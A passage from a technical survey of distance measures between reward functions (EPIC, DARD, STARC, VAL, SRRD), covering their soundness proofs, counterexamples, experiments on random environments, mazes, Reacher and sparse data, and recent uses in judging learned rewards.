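where D is the greatest distance between two points of the polytope. The range of returns under r₁ is at least w, the polytope's narrowest width. The worst-case regret is therefore at most D/w times ‖r₁ − r₂‖, which proves soundness for the standard distance.

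The proof of completeness uses a ball of diameter ε that fits inside the polytope. Crossing the ball at right angles to r₂, in the direction in which r₁ falls, lowers the return under r₁ by ε sin θ and leaves the return under r₂ unchanged. The range of returns under r₁ is at most D, so the worst-case regret is at least (ε/D) sin θ. If θ is more than 90 degrees, crossing the ball directly against r₁ lowers the return under r₁ by ε and raises the return under r₂. The published proofs extend both bounds to every choice of c, n and m, using the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors.

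For the triangle, these formulas put the worst-case regret between 0.38 and 4.2 times the standard distance. The upper bound is informative once the distance is below 0.24, whereas EPIC's bound required a distance below about 0.011. But the factor of 4.2 applies only to this transition rule, while EPIC's bound covers all transition rules.

The constants can be much worse in other environments. If the agent can hardly ever reach some state, the polytope is very thin in the directions that involve it, which makes w and ε small. Skalse and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist but don't show that they are moderate, so a user can't tell from a STARC distance of 0.05 alone how much return could be lost.

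Uniqueness follows from the two bounds. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works with the roles swapped. Skalse and colleagues say they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards. That is fair about which pairs of rewards count as close in the limit, but STARC metrics may still differ greatly in practice because the constants relating them may be large.

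### Why EPIC is not sound

The two-action gamble shows that EPIC lacks the upper bound. The next state is A or B with equal probability whatever the agent does. Suppose R gives 1 for action x and 0 for action y, so R and −R rank all policies in opposite orders. Now add to both a reward Z that is 5 when the next state is A and −5 when it is B. Z averages to zero for every state and action, so it changes neither order. The best policy for one of the new rewards is therefore the worst for the other, and the worst-case regret is 1.

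EPIC's canonical form doesn't remove Z. On the transitions from x to A, x to B, y to A and y to B, the canonical rewards are

(5.5, −4.5, 4.5, −5.5) and (4.5, −5.5, 5.5, −4.5)

The contribution of Z is ten times as large as that of R and orthogonal to it, so the correlation is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98 and the EPIC distance is 0.10. Making Z ten times larger reduces the distance to 0.01. As Z grows, the distance goes to zero while the regret stays at 1, so no constant U can work. VAL removes Z, and with the L2 norm and half the L2 distance, the distance between the two rewards is 1.

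DARD is identical to EPIC in this world, so it is not sound either. The STARC paper left this question open. Skalse and colleagues also prove that no distance of EPIC's type is sound if it removes only shaping, whatever the transition rule. Replacing EPIC's averages with another form that removes only shaping therefore doesn't help, as long as that form covers all transitions.

The EPIC distance can also be large between rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, it is 0.995 between R + Z and R − Z. Skalse and Abate show in their paper on sensitivity to misspecification that redistribution can bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1 from any starting reward.

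### What EPIC's own bound still provides

These results don't contradict the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because that bound measures regret relative to the L2 size of the reward. In the example, enlarging Z shrinks the distance but enlarges the reward, and their product stays near 0.5. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any two policies, with a constant that holds for all transition rules and starting states. But they object to measuring regret relative to the L2 size, because losing most of the return an agent could have gained is serious however large the numbers in the reward function are. This objection is convincing when the environment is known.

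EPIC, however, is meant to remain valid when the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a gridworld with slippery floors, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages to 1. If the other directions are treated in the same way, the two rewards are equivalent on slippery floors. On dry floors, where every move is straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

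The standard STARC distance between them is 0 on slippery floors and 1 on dry ones, so a low value in one environment does not guarantee a low value in an environment with different transitions. Skalse and colleagues reply that a user can measure the distance in the environment where the reward will be used, and that VAL needs only samples from that environment. This works if the samples are available in advance.

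EPIC can also fail for reasons other than its independence from the environment. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for taking action a in state s, receiving 1 if it stays in s and 0.5 if it moves to another state t. A second reward function swaps the two numbers. Under both, a policy does better the more often and the earlier it takes a in s, so the policy orderings agree for every transition rule. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.5, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is still 0.40.

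### The experiment on random environments

Worst-case theorems don't show how the distances behave on ordinary pairs of rewards, so Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics in randomly generated environments. The pseudometrics were built from different canonical forms, norms and metrics. The environments had 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, with typically about five possible next states for each state and action.

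Random rewards are almost always nearly orthogonal, so comparing them directly would have produced few small distances. Instead, the researchers generated pairs of rewards, moved from the first to the second in 16 equal steps, and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each comparison, they computed an optimal policy for both rewards and measured the regret under each reward of using the other's policy, as a share of the range of returns. They averaged the two regrets and calculated how strongly each distance function correlated with the result.

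| Canonical form | Correlation with L2 for both n and m | Best correlation with any norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| Smallest shaped version | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL is the only STARC canonicalization in the table. It beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, and scored 0.873 with L1 as both the norm and the metric. The smallest shaped version did no better than EPIC with L2, so VAL's improvement did not come from choosing a smaller representative.

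The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC class. It uses VAL without the averaging step, so it does not remove redistribution, but it measures the final distance with a norm that weights each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting may have much of the same effect as removing redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and discounts unlikely ones. Weighting also raised EPIC's correlation, from 0.778 to 0.823 with L2. Within the STARC class, the correlations of normalized VAL distances ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, depending on the norm.

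The experiment covers less than the theorems do, because it measures regret only for optimal policies, and a correlation reflects typical cases rather than the worst one. The way the researchers built the pairs may also have favored EPIC. Rewards in these environments have 4,096 dimensions, of which only 96 affect the ranking of policies. The researchers moved in equal steps from one reward to another, which changes the relevant and irrelevant parts together, so the irrelevant part still carries information about the regret. This method is unlikely to produce pairs like R + Z and −R + Z, which have the same irrelevant part but opposite relevant parts.

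Nyanhongo and colleagues describe VAL's advantage in correlation as marginal and the computation it requires as a significant limitation. Computing V means evaluating a policy, usually by an iterative procedure, which they find somewhat at odds with the aim of comparing rewards without the computation that training requires. In large environments, V requires a neural network, though evaluating one fixed policy still doesn't involve searching for a good one. If V contains errors but the average over next states is exact, the canonical form remains equivalent to the original reward, because any function of the state can serve as a potential. But two equivalent rewards may then get different canonical forms, and the measured distance between them will no longer be zero.

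## Using the distances to judge a learned reward (2020 to 2026)

A researcher can check a learned reward function by measuring its error on data held back from training, by training a policy on it and scoring the policy, or by computing its distance from a reference reward. A reward can pass any of these checks and still lead to bad behaviour.

### What each check misses

Held-out error is the easiest check to run. For the reward models used to train language models, it is usually the share of human comparisons that the reward model gets wrong. Skalse and colleagues object that a low error guarantees accuracy only on the distribution the data came from, and an agent that optimizes the reward leaves that distribution.

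Suppose an agent has one state and 1,000 actions, of which 500 earn 1 and 500 earn 0. A learned reward is correct except that it assigns 2 to one of the actions that earn 0. The learned reward has a mean absolute error of 0.002 on data from an agent that acts at random, and it correctly ranks 99.8% of the pairs of actions whose true rewards differ. An agent that optimizes the learned reward picks the action with the wrong value every time and earns 0.

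Training a policy would expose this fault, but the result depends on the training algorithm and the test environment. Wulfe and colleagues add that running an untried policy may be unacceptable in driving or health care. Estimating a policy's return from recorded data avoids this danger, but it still can't separate errors in the reward from errors in the policy.

Computing a distance requires no training, but the distance can be small even when the regret is large. With uniform coverage of the 1,000 actions, the EPIC and standard STARC distances between the learned and true rewards are both 0.063. This is consistent with the STARC guarantee, because the constant U must be at least about 16 in this environment.

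### Rewards learned in a maze

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the performance of trained policies. They used PointMaze, a simulation in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards with four methods, using synthetic data generated from the true reward. One fitted each transition's reward by regression, and another learned from comparisons between trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy, called the generator.

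The researchers also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They measured all distances in the original maze. They then trained new policies on each reward in that maze and in one with the wall moved across the old route. The returns below are calculated with the true reward and averaged over nine training runs.

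| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
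| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the separation held in the changed maze. They were less useful for finer comparisons. The reward learned from preferences was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward was, but in the changed maze it led to better policies than either the regression reward or the true reward. The sample was also small, with only four learned rewards.

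AIRL's results show that checking a policy can mislead, because the policy can do well even when the reward learned with it is poor. The two generators, the policies trained alongside the rewards, had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the learned rewards in the same maze did very badly.

Distances have a corresponding weakness, as Mirage shows. Random actions rarely reach the misleading spot, so Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards when the transitions came from a random policy. Its distance was only 0.00005 when they came from an expert. The fault appeared when the researchers mixed random and expert behaviour, because the mixture often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any test that treats the reward as a black box has predictive power only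 for the transitions it includes.

### Learned rewards that EPIC misjudges

Two years later, Wulfe and colleagues tested learned rewards in the simulated bouncing-balls task and in Reacher, a simulation in which a robot arm has to touch a target. They trained one network by regression on the transitions an agent makes. A second regression network also learned the rewards of impossible jumps between states, and a third network learned from preferences. The table gives distances computed on transitions from a random policy, averaged over five runs.

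| Task | Learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Regression with jumps | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Regression with jumps | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

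In the bouncing-balls task, the EPIC distance between the ordinary regression reward and the true reward was almost as large as it would be for an unrelated reward, although policies trained on the regression reward performed well. Adding jumps to the training data reduced the distance to 0.014 and left the return almost unchanged, so the large distance came from EPIC's use of impossible transitions. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the preference reward above the regression reward, even though policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much return.

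DARD ordered the regression and preference rewards correctly in both tasks. But in Reacher its distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, even though return fell from 82.3 to 32.8. The researchers also deliberately made the bouncing-balls test hard for EPIC by giving the networks the squared distance between s and s′ as an input, which they expected to cause errors on jumps.

The researchers repeated the DARD tests with learned transition models, which changed the distances very little with random coverage. With expert coverage in Reacher, however, the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 because small errors in the predicted states had a large effect on the rewards. An inaccurate transition model can therefore make a learned reward look better than it is.

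### Estimating a distance in a large environment

In a small environment, a computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly. For large or continuous environments, Skalse and colleagues describe an estimate based on the VAL canonical form:

1. Choose a reference reward and a coverage distribution.
2. Fix the policy that VAL requires, and don't update it during the procedure.
3. For each reward, fit a neural network V that predicts the policy's return from each state. To do this, run the policy and, after every step from s to s′, move V(s) towards R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).
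4. Sample states and actions from the coverage distribution, and sample next states for each pair from the environment. Use these and V to calculate the pair's VAL canonical reward.
5. Divide each canonical reward by its root mean square over the sample.
6. Take the root-mean-square difference between the two results.

Sampling is enough because the L2 norm of a list of n numbers is √n times their root mean square, and the factor √n cancels when the rewards are normalized, so the user doesn't need to know how many transitions exist. Instead of the last two steps, the user can subtract the mean from each canonical reward and compute the Pearson distance.

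Skalse and colleagues tried the procedure in Reacher, which has an 11-dimensional state space. They didn't halve the final distance, so the scale runs from 0 for equivalent rewards through about 1.41 for unrelated ones to 2 for opposite ones. They compared the true reward with four others:

| Reward | Estimated distance | Exact or expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
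| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but their magnitudes are wrong. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate for the shaped reward is too high because it sums absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both, because they weaken any correlation and so pull every distance towards 1.41, the distance at zero correlation. By the formula ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2ρ, the estimates correspond to correlations of 0.60 where the true value is 1 and −0.46 where it is −1. The fitted value networks are a likely source of these errors.

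These estimates are therefore no use in a regret bound, and any fixed threshold below 0.90 would reject a perfect reward. They also rank the rewards by only a narrow margin. The second target has only a fifth of the weight of the first, yet the estimate puts the reward with that target closer to a random reward than to the shaped copy. Anyone using the procedure can include a shaped copy of the reference reward, whose true distance is 0, to see how much of a measured distance is estimation error.

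### When few transitions have been recorded

The procedure above assumes that the user can look up the reward of any transition. Sometimes they have only a record of transitions with their rewards, and most transitions are missing from it. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end state. An agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

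EPIC's usual estimator fails when transitions are missing because it adds up only the recorded rewards but divides by the full number of transitions. In the original two-state example, the shaped rewards for leaving B are −10 and −4, which average −7. If only the −4 is recorded, the estimator still divides by two and returns −2, so the shaping no longer cancels. In a simulation with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues shaped the same reward with 1,000 random potentials and canonicalized each result. With all transitions recorded, the canonical value of one chosen transition was always the same. The standard deviation of that value rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

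DARD is less affected, but its last term can still need missing transitions, and it ignores the parts of the record far from s and s′. Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which starts from

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

Here A is a random action, S₁ is a successor of s′, S₂ is a successor of s, S₃ is any starting state in the record, and S₄ is a successor of S₃. All of these averages follow transitions that the agent can make, but they leave some shaping behind:

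γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

Four more terms inside the average remove it:

γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)

where S₅ is a successor of S₁ and S₆ is a successor of S₂. For example, γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) contributes −γ²Φ(S₁), which cancels the first leftover term, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ cancel among themselves. The last two terms can still involve missing transitions. But the starting states S₃ include the non-terminal successors of s, and S₄ includes the successors of s′, so the record should contain at least some of the transitions needed.

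Nyanhongo and colleagues prove bounds on the leftover shaping when the only missing transitions are those between states that don't normally follow each other. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. They define relative error as the leftover shaping divided by the product of Z and the number of terms in the method's formula. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, so SRRD's bound is half of DARD's even though both allow the same absolute amount of leftover shaping.

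The experiments are better evidence. On a 20 × 20 grid and in a bouncing-balls task, the researchers recorded rewards from a reward function and from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer recorded transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the recorded transitions covered at most 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance without canonicalization.

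In another experiment, they used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories. They derived a reward function from each set and assigned the set to the agent whose known reward functions were nearest. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Averaged over the 28 combinations, accuracy was 73.6% with SRRD, 70.0% with DARD, 69.9% with EPIC and 67.3% without canonicalization. SRRD's lead was statistically significant over EPIC in 22 combinations and over DARD in 24. The lead was clearest for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped.

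### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Robotics researchers have adopted EPIC as one of several measures. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) compares rewards learned from video with hand-written ones on four robot-arm tasks. The new method's distances of 0.47 to 0.54 improved on the 0.56 to 0.71 of three earlier methods, but they correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. On a furniture-assembly task the distance was 0.07, but the reference there was a division of the task into subtasks, and the method learns from the same kind of information.

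*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a system estimates, from 0 to 1, an agent's progress towards a goal described in words. The benchmark scores the estimates with a simplified EPIC distance for rewards that depend only on the state.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce less toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by comparing outputs from before and after the training. Because they knew the original reward, they could measure the recovered reward's STARC distance from it as well as its accuracy on pairs of outputs. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward misclassifies or scores almost equally, and it did better than standard methods on both measures. They treat each reply as a single action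 with no later states, which is a much simpler setting than the environments the distances were designed for.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. The researchers withheld each task's reference reward from the language model, then measured the EPIC distance between that reward and the generated ones, using transitions from a competent policy. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distances for four such systems were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision didn't reduce them. Across the 40 combinations of system and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

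Closeness to the reference didn't predict the benchmark score either. The rank correlation between the two was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four locomotion and control tasks. One possible reason is limited coverage, since a competent policy's transitions can fail to reveal a fault like Mirage's. Another is that EPIC is designed to ignore shaping. Shaping can make a reward much easier to learn from, and benchmark scores partly depend on this when training time is limited. In the bouncing-balls task of Wulfe and colleagues, policies trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6 and those trained on its shaped version had 12.0, although the distance between the two rewards is 0.

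### When nobody has the true reward

All these comparisons need a reference. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using distances for evaluation on recorded data when the data include the true rewards. Gleave and colleagues concede that true rewards are rarely available outside benchmarks and propose two substitutes.

One substitute for the true reward is a proxy trained on more human data. The triangle inequality then bounds the learned reward's distance from the true reward, but calculating that bound requires the distance between the proxy and the true reward, which can't be measured without the true reward. There is also less reason to judge a learned reward against a better proxy when an agent could be trained on the proxy instead. A proxy is most useful for comparing learning methods, for example to find one that needs less data.

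The other substitute is to compare learned rewards with each other. If rewards from different methods or data sets form clusters, Gleave and colleagues consider the larger clusters more likely to be correct. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a source of error, such as human raters who all overlook the same fault. Disagreement is more informative, because if two learned rewards are 0.6 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the true reward.

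Even a benchmark's own reward may be a poor reference. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies trained to walk or crawl in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the two human raters, who both co-wrote the paper, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers also wrote two simple control scripts, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference would also reward these movements.
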